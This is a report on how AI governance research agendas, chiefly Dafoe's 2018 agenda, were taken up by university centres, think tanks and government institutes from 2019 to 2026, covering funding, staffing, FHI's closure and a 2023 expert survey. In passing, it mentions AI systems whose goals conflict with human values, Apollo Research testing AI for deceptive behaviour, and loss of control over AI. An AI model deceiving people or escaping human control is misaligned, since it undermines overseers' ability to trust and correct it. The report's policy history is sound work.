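# How AI governance research agendas became the work of think tanks, universities and government institutes, 2019 to 2026

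## What did the early AI governance agendas ask for, and how can we tell that one was taken up?

AI governance means the laws, policies, norms and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. It is also the name of the research field that studies them and looks for better ones. From 2018 onward, researchers in the field published research agendas, which list the questions they think it should work on. University centres, think tanks and government-backed institutes in Britain, the United States, China and elsewhere have since hired staff, funded work and published reports on some of those questions, but not on others.

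The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who directed the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) at Oxford University, wrote the best known of the early agendas and some of the field's standard definitions. In *AI Governance: Overview and Theoretical Lenses*, the first chapter of a handbook edited by Bullock, Chen and colleagues, Dafoe (2022) defines AI governance both descriptively, as the policies, norms, laws and institutions that shape AI, and normatively, as the hope that these lead to good decisions. He adds that governance is much more than what governments do, so a company's internal rule or a professional norm counts too. The neighbouring field of AI safety deals with the technical question of how to build AI that behaves as intended.

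### Why the first researchers wrote lists

Very few people were working on AI governance in 2018. In *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), a podcast interview from May of that year, Dafoe counted "almost a dozen" people in his group. He thought the field was about where AI safety had been two years earlier. By 2018, safety researchers had agendas and leading laboratories working on them, while governance had many interested newcomers and no good way of matching them to problems.

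In a January 2018 talk at Stanford University, *Governing the AI Revolution*, Dafoe argued that leaders of governments and firms were asking for advice while scholars paid the subject almost no attention. A list of research questions was an easy way to respond. There was also a longer-term motive. In *Emerging Institutions for AI Governance*, a summary of the year 2020, GovAI described much of the field's work as preparation for a "constitutional moment", a chance to create institutions that last. That would justify collecting the questions years before anyone in power wanted the answers.

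### Dafoe's agenda of August 2018

Dafoe (2018) set out his questions over about fifty pages in *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*, after a first draft in July 2017. In its annual report for 2018, GovAI called the agenda the most comprehensive attempt so far to introduce researchers to the field's problems. GovAI was praising its own publication, but the claim was probably true at the time.

The agenda deals with extreme risks, and Dafoe is careful about what follows from that. He does not claim that extreme outcomes are likely, or even that they matter most. He chose them because he was writing for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who already gave priority to extreme stakes, many of them in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. He names four dangers:

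- AI could make totalitarian government much harder to overthrow.
- It could push great powers into war, possibly nuclear war.
- Developers could build superhuman systems whose goals conflict with human values.
- Competition could force everyone to trade away what they care about, a little at a time, in order to keep up.

He cited a survey in which the median AI researcher gave roughly a 10% chance that machines would outdo humans at every task within a decade, and a 25% chance within two decades. He warned that such forecasts were not especially reliable.

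He sorts the research into three clusters, with nine numbered parts in all, and compares them to aspects of building a new city. The technical landscape is like the price and strength of steel, which determine what is possible and at what cost. AI politics is like the quarrels between developers, residents and businesses. AI ideal governance is like the master plan for the city people would build if they could agree. In the Stanford talk, the third cluster was still called "AI governance". The later name is clearer because the cluster covers questions that arise once cooperation has succeeded.

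| Cluster | Part | One of its questions, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Technical landscape | 1. Mapping technical possibilities | Will many powerful capabilities arrive together, or some long before others? |
| | 2. Assessing AI progress | Which capabilities should people track, and how can they measure them? |
| | 3. AI safety | How much money, time and computing power does it take to make a system safe? |
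| AI politics | 4. Domestic and mass politics | Will cheap surveillance shift power towards authoritarian governments? |
| | 5. International political economy | If countries cut taxes to keep AI firms, could they agree on a global tax instead? |
| | 6. International security | Is a race to build AI more dangerous when the leader is only slightly ahead? |
| AI ideal governance | 7. Values and principles | How can groups with conflicting values settle on common principles? |
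| | 8. Institutions and mechanisms | Which arrangements would keep AI development safe while infringing least on freedom? |
| | 9. Positive visions | How can anyone convey the benefits of cooperation simply enough to motivate it? |

Some of these parts are close to working instructions and others are barely sketched. Part 2 is among the most concrete. Dafoe names five likely inputs to AI progress (computing power, talent, data, insight and money) and wants researchers to measure how much of each the leading companies and countries have. He also wants models that relate the inputs to results, and forecasts that people can later check. An appendix sets out what makes a good forecasting target. AI should be very likely to reach the target if some important event is at hand, such as AI becoming able to replace a large group of workers, and very unlikely to reach it otherwise. A target that engineers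 can hit by some trick fails the second condition. Dafoe also prefers targets with a near-term probability not too far from 50%, because forecasters learn very little from a set of targets that all have a chance below 1% when none of them comes true.

Part 3 covers how much reliable safety adds to the cost of developing a system. Dafoe calls the problem easy if safety adds 1–10%, of medium difficulty at 10–100%, and hard or nearly impossible above 100%. In the middle range, much depends on whether companies have the right incentives. Where safety is expensive and the rewards for being first are very large, ordinary regulation may not be enough.

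In Part 6 he discusses how countries might avoid or end a race, and describes four international bodies of increasing strength. The weakest would only set safety standards. The second would also verify compliance and authorise states to punish violators, roughly as the World Trade Organization does with trade rules. The third could enforce the rules itself. The fourth would control the dangerous technology directly, as American planners proposed for nuclear materials in 1946. He returns to institutions in Part 8, this time as a matter of ideal design, and asks how a body strong enough to provide security could resist both capture by a would-be dictator and the tyranny of a majority.

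Dafoe declined to say which of this work should come first, and called that a deliberate choice. He was willing to advise individuals, but for researchers as a community he thought a vast range of work was worth doing and that people should specialise according to skill and interest. He told Wiblin and Harris in an interview that hunting for the single most valuable problem was a poor strategy, because nobody yet knew which core problems were precise and self-contained enough to focus on. He did offer criteria (importance, tractability, neglect and personal fit), then advised starting with whatever question grabs you. He was not entirely neutral, since he introduced international security with "potentially most importantly" and called an international standards agency almost certainly worth pursuing.

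GovAI ended 2018 with five full-time researchers for the agenda's nine parts, so most of the work needed other people. Because the agenda did not rank those parts, any pattern in what institutions later took up comes mainly from the choices of researchers, funders and governments.

Most other agendas of the period covered one part of this subject in more depth. In February 2018 Miles Brundage and colleagues surveyed malicious uses of AI and proposed ways to forecast, prevent and mitigate them. *Advanced AI governance* (Maas 2023), a literature review for the Institute for Law & AI, also lists Jesse Clifton's agenda on cooperation and conflict (March 2020) and a set of open problems in "cooperative AI" by Dafoe and seven co-authors (December 2020).

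### Four signs of uptake

An organisation has taken up an agenda item, meaning one of the agenda's questions or proposals, when it makes the item part of its ongoing work. Outsiders can recognise this by four signs: a named programme, assigned staff, funding for more than one year, and published output.

Each sign is weak alone, but together they distinguish an institutional home from a passing interest. Some organisations announce a named programme and never hire anyone for it. Staff can have a topic in their job descriptions and spend the year on something else. The funding has to last more than one year because a one-year grant typically pays for a project, and the people move on when the report is out. The exact cut-off is arbitrary, but there has to be one. Published output proves that somebody did the work, but a single author can write a paper in a free summer.

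Published output is also the sign most likely to make it look as if an agenda was not taken up when it was. Maas estimated that his review captured at best about 70% of the work on many of its topics, partly because so much of the field's research is unpublished. Government bodies that handle security matters have further reasons not to publish. A thin publication record is therefore weaker evidence that an agenda was not taken up at a government institute than at a university centre.

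With the four signs in hand, each agenda item gets one of four grades:

- *Full home*: at least one organisation shows all four signs.
- *Partial home*: an organisation shows some of the signs beyond published output, but not all four. A researcher with a named project and a one-year grant would be typical.
- *Lost home*: an organisation once took the item up, then closed the programme or moved it to other work, and nobody has replaced it.
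- *None*: no organisation shows more than scattered papers. Papers alone can't earn a partial home, because nearly every item in Dafoe's agenda has attracted a few.

The grade applies to the agenda item rather than the organisation, and it can change from year to year. An organisation can thrive even when no institution still works on one of its old questions.

### Measuring capabilities against designing institutions

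Take two items from the 2018 agenda, the measurement of AI capabilities in Part 2 and the design of ideal institutions in Part 8.

In 2018 little work had been done on measuring AI. Dafoe could point to a web page run by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, for existing measures of AI performance, and to the prediction site Metaculus for near-term forecasts. Measurement is now part of the work of a standing government body in Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI), which began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It has staff who test advanced models and public money to pay them, and it publishes results.

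But the grade covers only part of what Dafoe asked for. He wanted measures of inputs as well as capabilities, broken down by country and company. An institute can test every new model without measuring how much computing power or talent China has. It is better to grade inputs and capabilities separately, and to give the grade of "full home" only to capabilities. Broad agenda items nearly always need to be split like this, because otherwise an organisation that answers one convenient part of a question gets credit for the whole.

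Dafoe called the whole third cluster, which includes ideal institutions, the least developed, both in his document and in the field. Early on, Nick Bostrom, Dafoe and Carrick Flynn wrote a paper on what policy should aim for in a world with superintelligent AI, and by 2020 GovAI was working on a "windfall clause", under which AI firms would promise in advance to share extreme profits. Five years after the agenda, though, Maas's review gave "ideal AI governance" three bullet points, against some twenty pages on lessons from history. That comparison slightly overstates the neglect, because Maas lists dozens of concrete proposals for new international bodies under another heading. Still, the record of those years contains only papers, and on that evidence the grade is none. One organisation paying people to work on the question for several years would be enough to change the grade.

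### Resemblance and influence

AISI's work on capabilities looks a lot like an item in Dafoe's agenda, but the resemblance does not show that the agenda helped to produce that work.

Organisations can reach the same question separately because they are reacting to the same events. When asked in 2018 why interest in the field had grown, Dafoe cited Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. An official who had watched AI improve could easily decide that the government needed to measure it without reading a research agenda. Dafoe also tried to include every question that might prove pivotal, so almost anything an AI institute later does will match something in his agenda. A match would be stronger evidence of influence if the agenda had contained only ten questions, or if the institute had adopted one that few people would think of independently.

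Sometimes the work came before the agenda. Dafoe and several colleagues released their survey of AI researchers' forecasts in May 2017, two months before the agenda's first draft. The later section on forecasting partly records work he and his co-authors were already doing.

Evidence that the list influenced the programme must connect the two and date from before the programme started. Four kinds of evidence can do this, and some are much stronger than others.

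Citations are the easiest evidence to find and usually the weakest. Maas cites Dafoe's agenda first among several "influential" ones, which is useful as a specialist's opinion but doesn't identify any question that someone worked on as a result. A citation next to a specific item in an institute's founding plan would be much better. Shared authors are stronger evidence. If someone helps write an agenda (Dafoe thanks about forty people in his) and then runs a programme on one of its questions, they very likely brought the question with them. Even so, both the agenda and the programme may simply reflect interests they already had. Grant text can settle more if it names the agenda item as the work being funded. The best evidence is a contract brief, the written statement of what an organisation wants an outside group to do. If a brief repeats an agenda's question in recognisable form and names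 the source, the main remaining doubt is whether the organisation would have commissioned the work anyway.

Two later agendas show how much this kind of evidence can establish. The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, listed about 400 questions in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) and wrote that it would probably choose its own future projects from them. If it does, its authorship and stated intention will together make a strong case that the agenda influenced its work. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), Reuel and colleagues thank GovAI for hosting a meeting on the draft, and several of them acknowledge money from Open Philanthropy, the largest early private funder of the field. These acknowledgements show that they had contact with a research centre and a funder, but not that either took up any of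 the problems.

A search for paper trails will also miss much of the agendas' influence. Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact*, guessed that perhaps 80% of the value of governance research lies outside the written product, in the expertise, reputation and connections that people acquire while doing it. He thought any detailed plan for the international control of AI written many years ahead was almost certain to fail, but that the people who had tried to write one would be better prepared when the moment came. The 80% is a personal estimate by someone who was running a research centre, but the mechanism is plausible, and others in the field have described similar ones. Maas summarises an account by Ben Garfinkel, a GovAI researcher, in which people shape AI by becoming decision-makers or advising them, by spreading good ideas, or by thinking of such ideas and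 making them credible. Staff lists can show who moved into government, but an idea that spreads through conversation may leave no trace, and the official who acts on it may sincerely believe it was their own. If an institute's work matches an agenda item but no document or person connects the two, influence is unproven but not ruled out.

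## Which university centres turned the questions into standing programmes?

Dafoe's centre, GovAI, is the first place to look for uptake because he both wrote the agenda and chose the staff. GovAI started in 2016 as a research group at Yale University. It became a programme at Oxford in 2017 and a centre there in 2018, both times within the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a group in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded FHI in 2005 to study the largest risks and opportunities facing civilisation.

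### GovAI inside Oxford

GovAI stayed small. By its own count, it had five full-time researchers in 2018, seven in 2019 and nine in 2020, plus 21 affiliates and collaborators.

GovAI's host, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), received two large grants from Open Philanthropy, £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of FHI's first researchers. The donation behind the second grant was the largest the philosophy faculty had ever received. GovAI raised smaller sums for its own work, including $276,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies.

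The first projects covered much of the agenda, but thinly. Jeffrey Ding related China's AI policy to the drivers of AI development, such as hardware, data and scientists, and built an index for measuring any country's AI potential. The index was close to the measures of inputs Dafoe had wanted. Baobao Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans for the part of the agenda on domestic politics. Peter Cihon studied the bodies that write technical standards and, as GovAI reported, found leading AI research organisations conspicuously absent from them.

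On international security, Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe modelled how the balance between attack and defence shifts as both sides invest more. In simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws, extra investment helps the attacker when spending is low and the defender once it is high enough. Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe went back to the agenda's nuclear example, the American plan of 1946. They found, according to GovAI's report for 2021, that radical schemes can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone's existence, but that the support can be tenuous and cynical.

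One or two people did most of the work on many of these projects, so GovAI supported the agenda as a whole more than any single item. The windfall clause shows the weakness of this arrangement, because by the end of 2020 three of the paper's six authors worked at OpenAI, GitHub and Georgetown University and were only affiliates of GovAI. Most agenda items at GovAI had, at best, some staff time and some output, but seldom a programme that could continue without its author.

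### Why GovAI left, and how FHI closed

GovAI left Oxford in 2021. According to GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, it left because Dafoe had the chance of a senior role at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Oxford would not let him hold both posts, and GovAI's status as an Oxford centre depended on his appointment. GovAI also said that it had already considered setting up a non-profit, partly because overheads would be much lower, and that most of its members worked elsewhere.

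Sandberg writes more bluntly that GovAI left to escape bureaucratic restrictions imposed by the faculty's administration. Both accounts are probably right. The announcement came out while several FHI researchers still needed the university's approval to join the new organisation, which was a good reason to be polite. The faculty had also frozen FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020, so a team that wanted to grow had little reason to try to stay. GovAI had raised $3.8 million as an independent non-profit by the time it reported on 2021.

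FHI did not recover from the freeze. Its staff peaked at about 40 just before the pandemic and had fallen back to the 2017 level by June 2022. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. A large part of the £13.3 million went unspent because the faculty had too few administrators to handle hiring and then stopped hiring altogether.

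Sandberg blames "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", though he warns that his history is not unbiased and concedes that FHI put too little effort into university politics. The journalist Tom Ough was more critical of FHI in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former member, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had designed its programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 with a letter criticising Bostrom for delegating badly and putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, but staff said the move was poorly received.

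In January 2023 Bostrom published a racist email he had written in 1996, along with an apology. Oxford suspended him during an investigation, then accepted the apology as sincere and let him return that August. He told Ough that the university denied any link between the email and the closure, which it attributed to a lack of operational capacity to manage FHI. The freeze came more than two years before he published the email, so the email cannot explain it.

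Oxford gave Ough only a general statement about reviewing its research structures, and the faculty's chair declined an interview. Ough points to the Global Priorities Institute, another young centre with very broad questions, which was still running in the same faculty when he wrote. He describes it as less zany and "more academically legible". So such a centre could survive under the faculty's rules, but they were much harder on one that hired few philosophers, cared little about journals and had outgrown the faculty.

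The closure mattered less for AI governance than it might have, because GovAI had left almost three years earlier and taken the research agenda with it.

### Georgetown: the same inputs, measured for Washington

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in Washington. The grant was large enough for CSET, unlike GovAI, to hire a full staff at once. Its audience was the American government from the start.

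Worries about extreme risk motivated the grant. Open Philanthropy argued in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* that national security officials were often too focused on technological superiority, which is not the same as security. A country can lead in AI and still suffer a terrible accident. Rivalry can also produce dangers nobody intended, such as an arms race or a first strike by a country afraid of losing its weapons. Better-informed officials might avoid some of these outcomes.

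Open Philanthropy also published its doubts. The advice might be premature, since so little was known about advanced AI, and drawing attention to AI and security might bring on harmful regulation too early. The case also depended heavily on CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence agencies' research organisation, and Open Philanthropy would have to reconsider if he left. He did leave, and later took charge of the research organisation RAND, but the support continued, which is a fairly strong sign that CSET had become an institution that could outlast its founder. Open Philanthropy recommended $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million over three years that August. The Hoya's *CSET receives 42 million grant set to self fund through 2025*, a report in Georgetown's student newspaper, gives a slightly higher figure for the last grant and names Dewey Murdick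 as director.

CSET calls its work data-driven and hired people with matching experience. Murdick, who started as its director of data science, had led metrics work at a large philanthropy and been chief analytics officer at the Department of Homeland Security. William Hannas had been the main analyst of Chinese science and technology at the CIA's open-source unit. CSET publishes data snapshots and translations alongside its reports, and runs the Emerging Technology Observatory.

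This method suited Dafoe's questions about the inputs to AI progress well. Within two years CSET had published on at least three of his five inputs (talent, computing power and data), always with a security or competitive angle. Remco Zwetsloot and colleagues wrote about keeping top AI researchers in the United States. Will Hunt and Zwetsloot examined American strengths in the workforce behind high-end chips. Husanjot Chahal and colleagues assessed how much of an advantage data gives in military AI. Work on measuring inputs now had a named programme at CSET, with staff, five years of funding and a steady flow of reports (over 120 by the time of The Hoya's article).

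Dafoe wanted to know how the inputs were distributed partly because that affects how dangerous a race would be for everyone, whereas CSET's early papers on talent and chips are about how one country can keep or improve its share. CSET's ten research areas include supply chains, workforce, biotechnology, "Compete" and "Peer Watch", but nothing resembling Dafoe's third cluster, on values and ideal institutions.

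It is hard to say how much of this came from the agenda. The two centres shared people. Helen Toner, CSET's first director of strategy, had worked at Open Philanthropy and then studied Chinese AI in Beijing as a GovAI affiliate. Zwetsloot belonged to both centres in 2019, and Carrick Flynn and Roxanne Heston, both present when the Oxford programme began, also went to CSET. They would have known the agenda well. But Matheny and Hannas came from intelligence work, where estimating a rival's technology is routine, and they would probably have counted Chinese engineers even without Dafoe's agenda.

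CSET's work can drift far from the reasons for its founding grant. *Outpaced*, a CSET report that Katherine Carroll wrote in August 2026, deals with the Authorization to Operate, the US government's formal process for assessing and approving software systems. Carroll argues that a decade of reforms failed because they left the underlying legal authorities, incentives and governance structures in place, and she recommends ways to get American technology to soldiers faster and securely. Her advice may well be good, but it is much closer to the pursuit of superiority than to the accidents and arms races that worried Open Philanthropy in 2019. One report can't represent a whole centre, but defence officials will naturally bring their own questions to a think tank that serves them.

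The Hoya expected the 2021 grant to sustain CSET through 2025, and the centre was still publishing in the second half of 2026. Other funders have given far less. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* lists a twelve-month grant of $275,000 in October 2024, less than 1% of Open Philanthropy's last big grant.

### Oxford's second programme

While FHI was winding down, the Oxford Martin School, another part of the same university, was building the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The school funds research that spans faculties and had paid for FHI's first years. The initiative was holding events by February 2024, when the US Deputy Attorney General spoke there. Its directors are Robert Trager, a scholar of international relations, and Maike Osborne, a professor of machine learning.

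After Oxford lost FHI, it recovered a good part of the centre's network through the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The initiative lists a core of about ten people and many more affiliates and doctoral students. Toby Ord, one of FHI's senior researchers, is on the staff, Garfinkel is listed as a postdoctoral researcher, and Dafoe is listed as a visiting fellow. Trager was a visiting researcher at GovAI in 2020, and the initiative's staff profile, *Robert Trager*, also lists a post for him at the independent GovAI.

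The funding is better documented than the start date. In March 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended about £4.25 million over four years for a programme in technical AI governance, which is technical analysis that helps people govern AI. *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative*, the grant notice from the funder, Good Ventures, says the money will support postgraduate students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting faculty. The grant is much more restricted than the millions FHI received in unrestricted funding, and much easier for a university to administer, because universities already know how to employ people in all three roles.

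The initiative works on several of the 2018 questions. The Oxford Martin School's page for *Agentic inequality* lists, among other titles, a blueprint for several countries to develop advanced AI together, a paper on taxing AI to reduce its economic risks, and a tool for building environments for evaluating frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). These fall under international security, political economy and the assessment of AI progress. The initiative's technical governance work has a four-year grant, doctoral places and named staff. The other topics have staff and output, but it is less clear whether any of them has its own funding.

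A main output of 2026 is another agenda, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026). It lists 29 authors, starting with the initiative's lead on best practices, whereas Dafoe wrote his agenda alone.

*Governing AI for the public good* (Oxford Martin School, 2026) describes the initiative as shaping debates at the United Nations and in the EU, Britain and the United States. Research centres often make such claims about themselves, and they are nearly impossible to check. The statement also claims, more concretely, that affiliates hold senior roles at the EU's AI Office and the British institute, and that the initiative ran an official dialogue ahead of the 2026 AI summit in India. Its researchers have also told MPs that Britain cannot rely on continued access to the world's most advanced AI.

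### Cambridge, Berkeley and Stanford

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge dates from 2012. Ó hÉigeartaigh, then FHI's administrator, became its founding executive director, and Sandberg calls CSER and FHI siblings. CSER covers all the ways civilisation might end, so its staff have always worked on pandemics and other dangers as well as AI.

Around 2019, CSER's AI work was mostly advice and exercises. CSER's *Six Month Report* (2019) describes advising the US bureau in charge of export controls and Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, and attending United Nations negotiations on lethal autonomous weapons. Shahar Avin, a CSER researcher, led the design of *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which players explore possible AI futures. CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report* also mentions a workshop on AI safety at a large computer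 science conference in New York in February 2020. This work overlaps with the agenda's part on international security and shows two of the four signs of uptake, staff and output, which is enough to count CSER as a partial home for the agenda in those years.

Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity encountered the agenda through technical standards. In 2019 it joined GovAI, the Future of Life Institute and a Cambridge centre in answering a US government request for views on AI standards, with Cihon of GovAI doing most of the work. Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation hosted a talk by Dafoe in January 2018. The submission and the talk show that the questions had reached both universities, but they required little of either one and don't amount to adopting the agenda.

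### What a university offers, and what it costs

The most obvious benefit of a university base is access to students. In 2019 over 250 people applied for the first GovAI fellowship, which had five places. More than 70 Georgetown students had worked on CSET's reports by the time of its 2021 grant, and the Oxford Martin initiative runs doctoral studentships in technical AI governance. Unlike fellowships, doctorates have to come from a university, and AI governance needs some people who hold one if officials and professors are to take the field seriously.

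The value of a university's name is harder to measure. Even in FHI's last years, its staff were reluctant to take the institute out of Oxford because they valued the university's name. The name probably helped them gain access to policymakers, and at least eight people from FHI spoke to the British parliament. GovAI's growth since 2021 suggests that a group with an established reputation can manage without a university's name.

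Universities also protect independence, sometimes through the rules that researchers find most annoying. When GovAI announced that Dafoe would help to lead the new non-profit while working at DeepMind, a reader asked how it could study the regulation of AI companies with an employee of one among its leaders. GovAI replied that people would withdraw from decisions in which they had a clear conflict of interest, and it later published a policy. The question was still fair, and whatever Oxford's reason for refusing the dual appointment, the refusal had kept the problem from arising there.

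That protection does not extend to CSET's funding, which comes from outside Georgetown. Three grants from Open Philanthropy total about $102 million. Murdick said the 2021 grant gave CSET more freedom to find the most important problems, which is plausible, since long, general grants do that. But if Open Philanthropy stopped funding CSET, being part of Georgetown would not cover its salaries.

The drawbacks of working inside a university were clearest in hiring. FHI could rarely make a senior appointment from outside philosophy, and the usual credential requirements kept out people with unconventional careers. New staff had to fit Oxford's pay scales. Because the university made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, FHI offered contracts of two or three years and renewed perhaps 30% of them. Sandberg counts this practice among the reasons for FHI's success, because it let the institute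 take chances on people. It is less suitable for a standing programme, which has to keep somebody on the same question for a long time.

Accepting money could be just as slow. FHI's administrators invented a unit called "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails it took to get one small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. During the pandemic, FHI researcher Jan Kulveit was offered philanthropic money to hire outside software engineers and extend a forecasting project to the whole world. Accepting the grant proved too difficult, and the extension never happened. GovAI found a way round the problem in May 2020. Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support* lists $450,000 that GovAI received through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit outside Oxford, to pay for visits by two senior researchers and a postdoc.

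Academic incentives also affect what gets researched. Niel Bowerman, once FHI's assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued highly cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". In its early years FHI took on less relevant projects to cover its costs. GovAI had private money by 2020, yet its publications that year included a study of women's suffrage and war and two on coercion between states, all for leading political science journals. These may have been the last papers from earlier projects, and such papers help political scientists stay employed, but they also took a small team's time away from the agenda.

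These drawbacks vary between universities. Joel Hellman, dean of Georgetown's School of Foreign Service, welcomed CSET because it studied subjects his school already considered critical and gave his students work they could use in Washington. Oxford's philosophers had no comparable use for a large group of computer scientists, biologists and political scientists. The Martin School, which exists to support research across faculties, now houses the kind of work that had outgrown the philosophy faculty.

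## How did independent think tanks divide up the questions?

Think tanks can hire people and accept grants without asking a faculty, which spares them most of the trouble FHI had at Oxford. But they depend on readers, usually officials, who influence which questions the think tanks choose. No one assigned the nine parts of Dafoe's agenda to particular organisations. GovAI and three other organisations that grew up around the early agendas mostly worked on what AI companies should do and how governments could influence them. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Carnegie Endowment and the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) already had readers in defence and foreign policy. When they began working on frontier AI, they tended to start with dangers those readers would recognise.

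### GovAI as an independent centre

For its first years outside Oxford, GovAI operated under a charity called Effective Ventures, and it planned to become a separate legal entity in 2024. By May 2024, Garfinkel was its director and it had 25 people in research and operations. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024*, it spent $3.9 million in 2023. Open Philanthropy, its largest funder, was about to promise enough to cover most of its costs for another two years. GovAI therefore had enough staff and money to sustain work on an agenda item, but it did not treat all items equally.

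Computing power received a lot of attention. GovAI went beyond the measurement Dafoe had asked for and studied how governments could use computing power as a policy tool. In a 2023 paper, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed requiring companies that rent out computing power to check who their customers are. Heim later left to lead similar work at RAND. GovAI also hired Sam Manning as its first staff researcher on job automation, a topic in the political economy part of the agenda.

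The third cluster, on values and ideal institutions, did worse. GovAI's researchers wrote or contributed to more than 60 outputs in the 15 months to March 2024. There were papers on international institutions among them, but the closest to Dafoe's "positive visions" was probably a single paper by Guive Assadi, *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*

GovAI has since moved further towards advice. Its *Annual Report 2024* included plans to create new teams on threat assessment and risk management and to do more work for American policymakers. In the *Annual Report 2025* (2026), Garfinkel wrote that the key question was "no longer whether AI will transform the world" but what decision-makers could do about it. This change is reasonable, though it probably leaves less time for questions that decision-makers aren't asking yet.

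### The 2023 survey of experts

In spring 2023 GovAI asked experts what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do to reduce its risks. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. GovAI invited 92 people, chosen largely for their publications and positions, and 51 answered. The analysis compared 25 respondents from AI companies with 13 academics and 13 people from think tanks and other non-profits.

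The respondents rated up to 50 practices from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and the average rating was 1.39. On average, about 85% agreed with a practice and fewer than 5% disagreed. A majority agreed with all but one of the practices. For seven practices, 98% agreed, including risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities, outside audits of models, and red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses.

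Support was weakest for several practices that would make companies slow down or involve others. Notifying rival companies before a release averaged 0.4, avoiding big jumps beyond existing models 0.6, and letting other companies scrutinise a model 0.7. Company staff rated telling a government before release at 0.5 and academics rated it at 1.5, but the groups were too small for the difference to be reliable. These practices are among the closest on the list to Dafoe's questions about races, one of the agenda's central worries.

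Vague wording probably raised the level of agreement, as Schuett and colleagues accept. Someone can support testing for dangerous capabilities without having a view on what a company must do when it finds them. The sample also leaned towards experts the authors knew. Company staff agreed with the list more than academics did (1.54 against 1.16). People closest to the technology may worry about it more, but the list also drew partly on what their employers already did or planned to do.

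The popular practices have done fairly well since. AISI's staff now test models for dangerous capabilities. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) that loss of control over AI now appears in some companies' safety policies, in California's Senate Bill 53, and in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

GovAI shared the survey results with policymakers in Britain and the EU, but the survey probably deserves only modest credit for any of this. OpenAI had already commissioned outside tests of GPT-4 before the survey began. Practices that companies had not yet started would be a better test of the survey's influence. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues found no public sign that any of the leading companies had a chief risk officer, a board risk committee or an internal audit team, all of which respondents moderately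 supported. The case for the survey's influence would be much stronger if companies had adopted these soon afterwards and cited it.

### China, law and British policy

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), founded in 2023, worked on a practical question from the agenda's part on international security. For IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, researchers searched open sources for government-linked Chinese bodies that Western safety institutes could talk to, and recommended five. China later launched its own network, CnAISDA, and the paper had already described most of its member institutions, which suggests the method was sound. The same researchers then wrote Carnegie's study of the network with Scott Singer. IAPS also advises the US government on technical rules, such as what developers of advanced models should have to report.

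The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), which published Maas's review, took up the legal side of Dafoe's question about how to keep AI development safe while infringing least on freedom. One of its main proposals, "law-following AI", is that developers should design AI agents to obey the law. According to LawAI's *Annual Report 2025*, its core team grew from 20 to 28 that year. Its director, Christoph Winter, advised the European AI Office on the Code of Practice and recommended law-following AI to the European Parliament. This gave LawAI's research an unusually direct route to regulators, although we can't tell from Winter's role which passages of the Code, if any, drew on LawAI's work. LawAI also counted more than 30 publications in 2025, and applications for its seasonal research fellowship rose from 638 to 6,089 in a year. It has a stronger claim than most to be an institutional home because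 its staff, programme and output are easy to find.

The evidence is thinner for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that works on extreme risks. Jess Whittlestone, then its head of AI policy, and Nikhil Mulani proposed a British scheme for sharing information about foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many uses. Whittlestone was also first author on a response to the government's review of computing power. GovAI lists both pieces among its outputs for 2023 and early 2024. They show that the two organisations worked together on British policy, but they are weaker evidence that either had a standing programme.

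### The older think tanks

CNAS, a Washington defence think tank founded in 2007, was interested in extreme risks from AI by 2023, when Paul Scharre, one of its senior experts, wrote the article *How to Prevent an AI Catastrophe* with Markus Anderljung of GovAI. CNAS now lists an AI Policy Lab among its research areas, and in 2026 it featured a report called *The AGI Moment* alongside others on munitions and veterans.

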